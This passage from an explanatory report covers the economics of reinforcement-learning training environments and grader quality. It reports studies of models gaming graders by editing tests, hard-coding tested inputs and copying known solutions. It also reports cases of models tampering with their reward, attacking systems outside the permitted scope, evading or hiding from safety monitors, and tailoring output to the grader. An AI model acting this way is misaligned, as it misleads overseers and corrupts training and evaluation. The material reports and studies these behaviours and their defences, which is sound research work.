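Older data-labelling firms, such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments too. They can staff a project faster than an AI lab could hire. They also sell supervision, which the industry has often lacked. According to *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, when Surge's head Edwin Chen worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook, vendors sent him data full of errors by poorly paid people without relevant backgrounds. Surge recruited more selectively and paid around $30 an hour. It faces a lawsuit in California over unpaid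 wages and the classification of its workers.

AI labs also build tasks themselves, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. Scale AI was once one of the largest suppliers, but Kourabi and Patel report that several labs mostly stopped buying from it after Meta absorbed most of the company, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were ordering. OpenAI is building an in-house team to reduce its reliance on outside firms. Google has the advantage of owning Sheets, Docs and Drive, so it doesn't need to copy them.

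Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think Anthropic wants many competing suppliers to bring prices down. They say OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall.

Environment building and expert labelling are also merging. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications over two years. Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the tasks run (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

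### What buyers pay

Barber and Denain's interviews are the best public source on prices. They held calls with nine people, received written answers from nine more, and had another four check the results. The 18 respondents worked at environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs", which are newer AI developers such as Cursor. Some of the prices come from only one or two respondents.

| Item | Reported price | Basis |
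|---|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–2,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Very complex software-engineering task | About $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain's interviews |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Contract with an AI developer | $300,000–500,000 | One neolab researcher |
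| Larger contract | $1 million or more per quarter | One founder |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |

The premium for exclusivity makes sense for the seller, because a vendor that could have sold the same task to four or five labs has to charge a single buyer about four or five times as much to earn the same revenue. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates websites, and that labs reuse such environments for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million.

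Buyers also specify how hard the tasks should be. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One said a useful mixture has some tasks with a 0% pass rate, some at 5% and some at 30%, with the hardest becoming learnable as training proceeds. A task may be ready to discard once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

The one-success rule is a rough filter. If a task's true pass rate is 2%, the chance of no success in 64 independent attempts is 0.98⁶⁴, or 27%, so a buyer would reject more than a quarter of such tasks. With 128 attempts, the figure falls to about 8%. The better reason for the upper limit is probably that the model has little left to learn from tasks it usually passes. A task with a 70% pass rate still produces a training signal almost every time, because only about 6% of groups of eight rollouts all earn the same score.

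Quality control limits the supply of tasks more than a shortage of experts does. A researcher at a neolab said it was hard to motivate contractors, check their work and make sure they hadn't asked a language model to do it. One founder said the only thing holding back the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. A lab researcher complained that vendors often use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

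### The compute behind each task

The purchase price is only part of the cost, because the model then has to attempt the task over and over. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this second cost for Mechanize, which sells such tasks:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 over the task's life

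A rollout on SWE-bench Verified takes about 20,000 tokens, and in the firm's experience, tasks at the frontier took about 100,000 in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues forecast the number of tokens in their calculation by assuming another year of fivefold growth, to about 500,000. At the 2025 length, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs, so they put the sensible minimum price of a task at around $500 at the time.

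Erdil and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 was trained with 64 rollouts per question, but DeepSeek's own paper describes 16. Using 16 would reduce the lifetime cost from $2,400 to $600.

The total is the product of the assumed values, so it changes in proportion to each of them. The last two rows of the table below use figures from *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that doesn't sell tasks.

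| Assumptions | Cost per rollout | Rollouts over the task's life | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's forecast | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Rollouts of 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| 16 rollouts per run | $7.50 | 80 | $600 |
| One training run only | $7.50 | 64 | $480 |
| Tokens at $3 per million | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Ten training runs | $7.50 | 640 | $4,800 |
| Redwood Research, low | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
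| Redwood Research, high | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

The two estimates differ most in the cost of a rollout. Erdil and colleagues use the retail price of output from xAI's Grok 4 model, reasoning that a developer could sell the same computing time to customers. That is a fair measure for a developer with more customers than it can serve, but one with idle chips bears only the cost of running them, which should be lower. The calculation also charges the output price for the whole transcript, although in an office task much of the transcript consists of emails and query results that the model only reads. On the other hand, it leaves out the cost of updating the weights.

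Measuring a task's pass rate with 128 rollouts would cost $960 at Mechanize's figures, about half the price of a $2,000 task.

These estimates can be used to budget a training set. Suppose a developer wants 1,700 office tasks that run in copies of five applications. Mehta and colleagues trained on the same number of coding tasks. The low case assumes five simple copies and Redwood Research's lowest compute estimate. The middle case assumes four simple copies, one faithful copy and groups of 16 rollouts. The high case assumes five faithful copies and Mechanize's full forecast.

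| Cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 tasks, at $200, $1,000 or $2,000 each | $340,000 | $1,700,000 | $3,400,000 |
| Five application copies | $100,000 | $380,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Compute, at $10, $600 or $2,400 per task | $17,000 | $1,020,000 | $4,080,000 |
| Total | $457,000 | $3,100,000 | $8,980,000 |

Paying four times as much for exclusive rights to the tasks and copies would raise the middle total to about $9.3 million. That may overstate the increase, because Barber and Denain don't specify whether the usual $200–2,000 is for a shared task or an exclusive one. Vendors also often sell tasks and environments together, so the first two rows may include some of the same work.

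The human work, which consists of the tasks and the application copies, costs more than compute in all three cases. Compute costs more than the tasks alone only in the high case, which assumes long rollouts at retail prices and several training runs. Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks is also strongest under those assumptions.

### Whether better tasks are worth the money

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements: each is worth more when the other is plentiful. They compare spending $2,400 of compute on a task bought for $100 to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on low-paid contractors and automatically generated tasks.

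A developer can make the complementarity argument more exact by comparing the total cost of each task, including compute. With $2,400 of compute per task, replacing a $100 task with a $1,000 one raises the total from $2,500 to $3,400. If the model learns over 36% more from the better task, the developer gets more for its money. With only $10 of compute, the same replacement raises the total from $110 to $1,010, and the model would have to learn about nine times as much to justify the higher price. Expensive tasks therefore make most sense for developers that do long rollouts on large models.

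A developer can also avoid much of the waste by testing cheap tasks first. Eight trial rollouts cost $60 at Mechanize's rates and would reveal many tasks that the model always passes or always fails. They would be less effective at revealing a faulty grader, because its scores can vary as much as a sound grader's.

The prediction has proved only partly correct. Barber and Denain's usual range ends at $2,000, a little below the predicted "a few thousand". Labs still buy a lot of work from contractors, although much of it now comes from well-qualified professionals. Labs also still use generated tasks. AI agents built thousands of environments for MiMo-V2.6, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

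Redwood Research agrees that tasks can justify high prices. It suggests spending as much on an environment, to within a factor of ten, as on the compute for training in it. It disputes that AI will suddenly leap ahead once labs get good environments, a prediction some people base on the poor quality of existing ones.

Its main reason is that labs were already improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing rate of progress includes those improvements. On this view, steady AI progress is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. Redwood Research counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and large-scale generative pretraining.

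The essay answers several objections. One is that labs may have neglected environments until recently and will now catch up. Redwood Research replies that the money and staff would have to come from other projects that were nearly as productive. Another is that labs may waste much of their compute on badly run training and will soon stop. Redwood Research replies that labs keep making new mistakes because they are always scaling up, and that even a fourfold gain in efficiency amounts to only about half a year of progress.

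A third objection is that AI systems will learn to build good environments themselves. Redwood Research expected this to help gradually, because models would be able to help build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. The evidence from MiMo-V2.6 is mixed. Agents built large numbers of environments for it, but *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of those Xiaomi released had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to the code.

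Mechanize and Redwood Research can both be right. A lab may waste compute on bad tasks, and fixing that may be one of the many improvements that keep progress on its usual course. Mechanize supports its view with a calculation whose assumptions are visible, though it sells tasks and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Redwood Research, which sells no tasks, relies on a judgement about how past progress came about. Neither compares a model trained on good tasks with one trained on bad tasks using the same compute.

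### How large the market is

The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, which Barber and Denain cite, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. That amount is small compared with the company's spending on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) cites Anthropic's stock-market filing for the $8.945 billion, which covers the first six months of 2026. Half a year of the discussed environment spending would equal about 6% of that expense, which includes much more than reinforcement learning.

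Mercor's accounts show what customers actually paid. The Information obtained financial documents in July 2026, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised them in Chinese. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These sales include evaluations and other training data as well as environments.

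Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts it contracts, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. If the same share applied to individual tasks, a $200 task would leave $133 for experts and a $2,000 task would leave $1,333. At $100 an hour, the rate Redwood Research assumes for a decent software engineer, that would pay for 80 minutes of work on the $200 task and about 13 hours on the $2,000 task. Eighty minutes is very little time to write a multi-step task, solve it, build a grader, have someone else attempt it and fix what went wrong. At the $30 an hour that Surge paid, the $200 task would cover nearly four and a half hours.

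Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying experts and other direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. One way it could raise its margin is by selling the same environment to several customers. Investors seem to find the plan credible. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to build more environments.

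Surge may be of similar size. Kourabi and Patel believe its annual revenue is close to $1 billion, but they give no accounts to support this.

Estimates for China are less certain. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs in the business, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general and does not list spending on environments separately.

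Known sales account for only a small part of that sum. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese labs provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, or more than $6 million. AfterQuery, another American vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. If Mercor's sales continued at that quarterly rate, the two companies' combined total would be perhaps $75–80 million a year. Surge and the other sellers would have to supply more than $400 million for the estimate to be right.

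There is better evidence that some environments have been sold. According to EconoTimes, the publication ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel say that environments from Surge played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they give no comparison with models trained without those environments.

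Chinese labs also build their own environments. According to an account quoted by bayesiansapien (2026), the data on sale to them is fairly poor, so their researchers spend considerable time on this work. CMLKevin and Sun, who want to offer an auditing service, add that these labs assign few people to checking what they buy.

The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the American data vendor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government can use existing law to stop sales to Chinese developers. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two other data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive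 denies that the company helped anyone copy American models.

### Price and training value

Exclusivity raises a task's price without changing what a model learns from it. An exclusive refund task costs four or five times as much as a shared one, and the buyer pays the difference to keep competitors from training on it.

The value of a task also depends on who is using it and when. A refund-report task that a developer's model passes 5% of the time may be worth buying in January but useless by June, when the developer's next model passes it every time. The same task might still be too hard for a smaller developer's weaker model. A developer that already owns 500 refund tasks will gain less from another one than from its first expense-claim task.

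Interviews can show what buyers ask for, but many sellers can't say how well their products work. Founders told Barber and Denain that they often don't know whether a customer uses an environment for reinforcement learning or to collect examples for supervised fine-tuning. The labs that could measure the effect have good reason to keep the results private. An interviewee's claim that training on mathematics tasks carries over poorly to other skills is an informed opinion that needs experimental confirmation.

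Mercor, a company that sells tasks, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. According to EconoTimes, the model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200–2,000 per task, the training set would cost roughly $390,000 to $3.9 million, or an average of $34,000–345,000 for each percentage point gained, excluding compute. To decide whether to buy another hundred tasks, a developer would need to know how the score rose as tasks were added, for instance after 500, 1,000 and 1,500.

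## Audits of graders and reports of gaming

A developer that buys 1,700 tasks also buys 1,700 graders, and the model is trained as if every score were correct. Graders err by rejecting correct work or accepting incorrect work.

### What each error teaches the model

Suppose the model attempts the refund report four times. The first two reports are correct and use different names for the amount column, which the instruction allows. The third misses a refund. In the fourth, the model finds the expected total in a forgotten file and writes it under an incomplete list of refunds. The table gives each rollout's GRPO advantage under three all-or-nothing graders.

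| Rollout | Sound grader | Grader that insists on one column name | Grader that checks only the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, column called "Amount" | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Correct, column called "Refund (EUR)" | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Missed a refund | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Copied total, incomplete list | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

Training with the strict grader discourages a correct report as strongly as one that misses a refund, while training with the lenient grader reinforces copying the total as strongly as doing the work.

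Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a grader rejects correct work with probability a and accepts wrong work with probability b, regardless of how the model did the work, a correct rollout earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. With both error rates at 10%, the gap between these rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. On long tasks, where few rollouts succeed, even a low rate of false acceptance can mean that most rewards go to wrong work. At the 1.5% success rate of the 40-step report, a grader that accepts 5% of wrong reports passes more than three wrong ones for every correct one.

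Systematic errors are worse because the model can learn to cause them. Suppose honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and 5% of rollouts use a shortcut that always passes. The average reward is then 0.335. The shortcut earns 0.665 more than that and honest work earns 0.035 less on average, so training favours the shortcut from the first update. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, treats reward hacking as a special case of the grader accepting wrong work, in which the model exploits the grader's weakness.

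### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench takes bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and grades a model's fix with hidden tests, most of which the projects' developers wrote to accompany their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review.

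OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. A problem counted as flawed if its tests or description made it extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. By that standard, 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) were flawed.

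The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the developers' original change had fixed three, and the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

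The 59.4% figure applies only to a sample of problems that a strong model failed, where faulty graders should be more common than in the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 problems outside the sample may include more. The sample is also likely to miss graders that accept wrong work, because models tend to pass those problems.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for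 some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark only a few months after making it.

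The best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

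These findings matter for training because developers build many training tasks in the same way. The Qwen team's pipeline takes a code change from GitHub, separates the fix from its tests, and confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. This proves that the grader runs and accepts one correct solution, but not that it accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 flawed problems still got through. A pipeline that produces thousands of tasks with less review probably has a larger share of flawed tasks.

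The minimum pass rates that buyers require filter out many tasks whose graders reject everything, but not tasks whose graders accept wrong work, because those tasks look solvable.

The Qwen team filtered tasks with an AI agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. Its best set-up had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 91 for judging whether instructions were clear, but only 81 for judging whether the tests matched them. Bad tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved. Compared with training on unfiltered tasks, reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

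### How often models game their graders

A grader's scores don't show how often models have gamed it, so researchers need another way to detect gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. It told models that the instructions took priority, so any pass meant that the model had cheated.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained programming problems, it cheated on 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases. No correct solution could pass these tests, so the rates overstate how often models cheat on sound tasks.

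Flawed graders create such situations in real training sets. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking far more prevalent on 9 ambiguous programming problems than on 145 unambiguous ones, though the sample was small. A grader that rejects correct work may therefore also encourage gaming, since honest work gets no reward.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured gaming on tasks that can be solved honestly. It gave coding agents visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. Ordinary mistakes can also cause a gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, and uses a monitor to look for code that copies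 test values or returns fixed answers.

Another way to detect gaming is to plant a known weakness in each environment and record whether the model exploits it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 command-line environments and has released 2,225 recorded attempts. No judge has to interpret the model's behaviour, but the method detects only the planted exploits.

Rates of gaming can also be high on unmodified benchmarks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

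The best evidence from training comes from the Qwen team, which trained a model on software tasks with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour. The table shows the results averaged across three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
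| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at pass rates would have chosen the unmonitored model. In that run, the pass rate could stay high while clean performance fell sharply late in training. The monitor used in training also produced these counts, so the 0.6% excludes any gaming it did not detect.

Findings are mixed on whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally found higher cheating rates in more capable models, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger models. The measures differ, and a strong model may need to cheat less often on solvable tasks but still be better at cheating when it is stuck.

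### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

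In a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour spread more narrowly. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked systems outside the permitted scope to get an answer key. The original model never made unauthorised attacks in those tests. The trained model also tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. Where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, it appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sabotage of research.

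Both studies report that cheating on coding tasks can lead to harmful behaviour on other tasks, but they differ on whether this behaviour also occurs when the model has no score to gain. Qi and colleagues deliberately used hackable environments, which they consider a plausible stand-in for a training run without serious efforts to prevent hacking. Their result doesn't measure the risk from a run with a few faulty graders among thousands of sound ones.

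*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether such models learn to write what they believe their grader prefers. The researchers took versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and a user or developer who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If a model tries to write what it believes its grader prefers, the two copies should write different code.

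The difference grew over the run, while sensitivity to other authorities changed little. In two honesty tests, the later version's behaviour also depended much more on what the model believed the grader rewarded. A model like this can score well on a safety test by working out what the test rewards.

### Language models as graders

When a language model has to grade the work, as with the summary for the finance director, a rubric makes its judgements more consistent. The Qwen team scored web pages built by eight models on 671 tasks, using checklists averaging 26 items. Different judging models ranked the eight in almost the same order, and their rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91.

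Agreement on individual pages was much weaker. The judges matched the human verdict in only 34–41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, although ties may explain some of the mismatch. The ranking of eight models averages judgements over hundreds of pages, which cancels many errors. But GRPO compares a handful of rollouts of one task, so it depends on the individual judgements.

Researchers usually measure a judge by comparing its yes-or-no decisions with those of experts. Raw agreement can mislead: if reports meet 90% of the criteria, a judge that always answers "yes" agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

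κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that always outputs "yes" gets a kappa of 0. Balanced accuracy, another correction, averages a judge's accuracy on criteria the work meets and its accuracy on criteria the work fails, so the same judge would score 50%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' judgements with human labels on 2,458 rubric decisions. Two groups of annotators labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% (κ = 0.81), then resolved their differences. Among the models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports, at 94.7% against a human average of 94.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding transcripts, at 89.4% against a human average of 90.5%. The transcripts averaged 49,400 tokens,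 seven times the length of the reports. Before labelling, the researchers removed criteria that called for subjective preference, so a criterion such as "useful to a finance director" would probably have been excluded.

Errors of this size matter more when a rubric is long. Suppose a judge gets each item right with probability 0.894, independently, and a refund report meets all 12 of its criteria. The judge would recognise all 12 only 26% of the time, so an all-or-nothing reward would reject most perfect reports. With partial credit, a perfect report would average 0.89, with a typical error of about one item.

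Training also tends to use cheaper judges because they must score so many rollouts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used the small open model GPT-OSS-20B and found that it agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 rubric items (κ = 0.76). On the coding transcripts of Peng and colleagues, the same model's balanced accuracy was only 72.3%. A judge that works well on short reasoning problems may therefore work poorly on long rollouts. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports agreement of 75–86% for its judges on a sample of 100 decisions.

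In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with each of five judges, and the resulting models' scores differed substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving confident judges more weight and leaving out rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any one judge alone on both of the paper's tests.

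In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information from one judging model. A judge normally outputs a single score, such as 4 out of 5. They instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a judge whose probability is split between 4 and 5 might give 4.4. They also repeated the evaluation and split the question into separate criteria.

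In one test, a judge compared pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, one successful and one failed, so guessing would be right half the time. Scoring on a 20-level scale raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%, and combining three criteria raised it from about 76% to 78.3%. Even the improved judge chose the failed attempt in more than a fifth of pairs.

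In one example, an ordinary judge compared the same two attempts 100 times, tying them 88 times and picking the right one 12 times. The finer score never tied them, but it picked the right one 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. In GRPO, a tie between two rollouts favours neither, while a wrong ranking trains the model towards the worse one.

Kwok and colleagues also used the scores in training, adding them to a reward for actual success. Training then needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach the same success rate on a simulated robotics task, and about 1.1 times fewer on mathematics. Neither experiment involved long office or software tasks. Repeated scoring averages out a judge's random errors but not a consistent bias toward confident prose, so a model could still game such a judge by writing confidently.

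Models do find such weaknesses. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages with a judge that saw only code and screenshots, the models wrote more and more code to raise their scores. The team then had software click through each page in a browser and gave the judge a recording. With this change, the pages scored higher on the team's tests and code length stayed stable. For the refund report, a comparable judge would open the spreadsheet and change a figure to see whether the total updates.

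### Defences and the evidence for them

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance and stopped them from cheating by editing tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way, but not for models that wrote code to suit the tests they could see.

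**Isolating the grader.** The model shouldn't be able to alter the program that scores it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grader runs in a separate container on a copy of the model's files. *FrogNano* (2026), which trained a small coding model, discards the model's changes to the test files before grading. It therefore counts attempts at gaming separately from attempts that could have affected the reward. For example, if the model weakens a test that the harness later overwrites, that counts only as an attempt.

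The Qwen team removed later code changes from each repository's history and turned off network access where the task didn't need it. After this, rollouts that tampered with the grading software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts. Those that retrieved a ready-made solution still passed 72% of the time. These are correlations, and models may tamper more on tasks they find hard. Still, the pattern suggests that these changes removed much of the benefit of tampering but not the benefit of looking up answers.

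**Checking existing behaviour.** Most graders in *Multi-step SWE* retest what the model built in earlier steps, and any failed check sets the reward for that step to 0. When the task is to speed up code, the model earns a reward only if the code beats a set speed and still gives correct outputs. Like the gate that Mehta and colleagues used, these checks protect only the behaviour that a test covers.

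When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Clear instructions also helped. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with loose prompts, but 1% and 33% of the time, respectively, when the prompt told them to stop and explain any faulty test.

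Simply asking for honesty is less effective than the prompts of Zhong and colleagues, which told the model what to do instead of cheating. In a 2025 test by the evaluator METR that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer likely intended.

**Revising the monitor during training.** The Qwen team's monitor checks commands, network use and file changes against a list of suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads recent rollouts, especially those that passed or that triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcuts to the list. This automates some of the repeated revision that makes tasks expensive for people to build. Monitors can also read the model's reasoning, but Rogero cites OpenAI research in which penalising suspicious reasoning led models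 to hide their intentions and keep hacking the reward.

In "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. Hacking then counts as following instructions, which seems to make it less likely to spread into other bad behaviour. Rogero describes the method as better at limiting this spread than reinforcement learning from human feedback, but poorly understood and with known gaps. The method limits the consequences of hacking without repairing the grader, so the model may still learn to copy totals instead of reconciling refunds.

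### Errors that nobody looked for

Developers can find overly strict graders by auditing the tasks a model fails, and they can plant a trap to detect models that exploit it. To look for other errors, they can review a random sample of tasks, including ones the model passes. If reviewers read 100 random tasks from a set of 1,700 and find no faulty graders, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the graders are faulty, which still allows for about 50 bad tasks.

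The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every fault they see. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The AI-assisted review of the same flagged tasks put the figure at 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the first filter had not flagged. The automated monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested also missed some cheating, catching 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

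## Scaling experiments with compute, tasks and environments

A developer with money left can train for longer on the tasks it has, buy more tasks or pay for new environments. Scaling experiments estimate how much each choice would improve the model. Researchers repeat a training run while changing one quantity, fit a curve to the results and, in the best studies, check whether the curve predicts the result of a larger run.

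### Longer training on the same tasks

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) to study longer training. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, so extra compute meant more passes over the same problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the same set.

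They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

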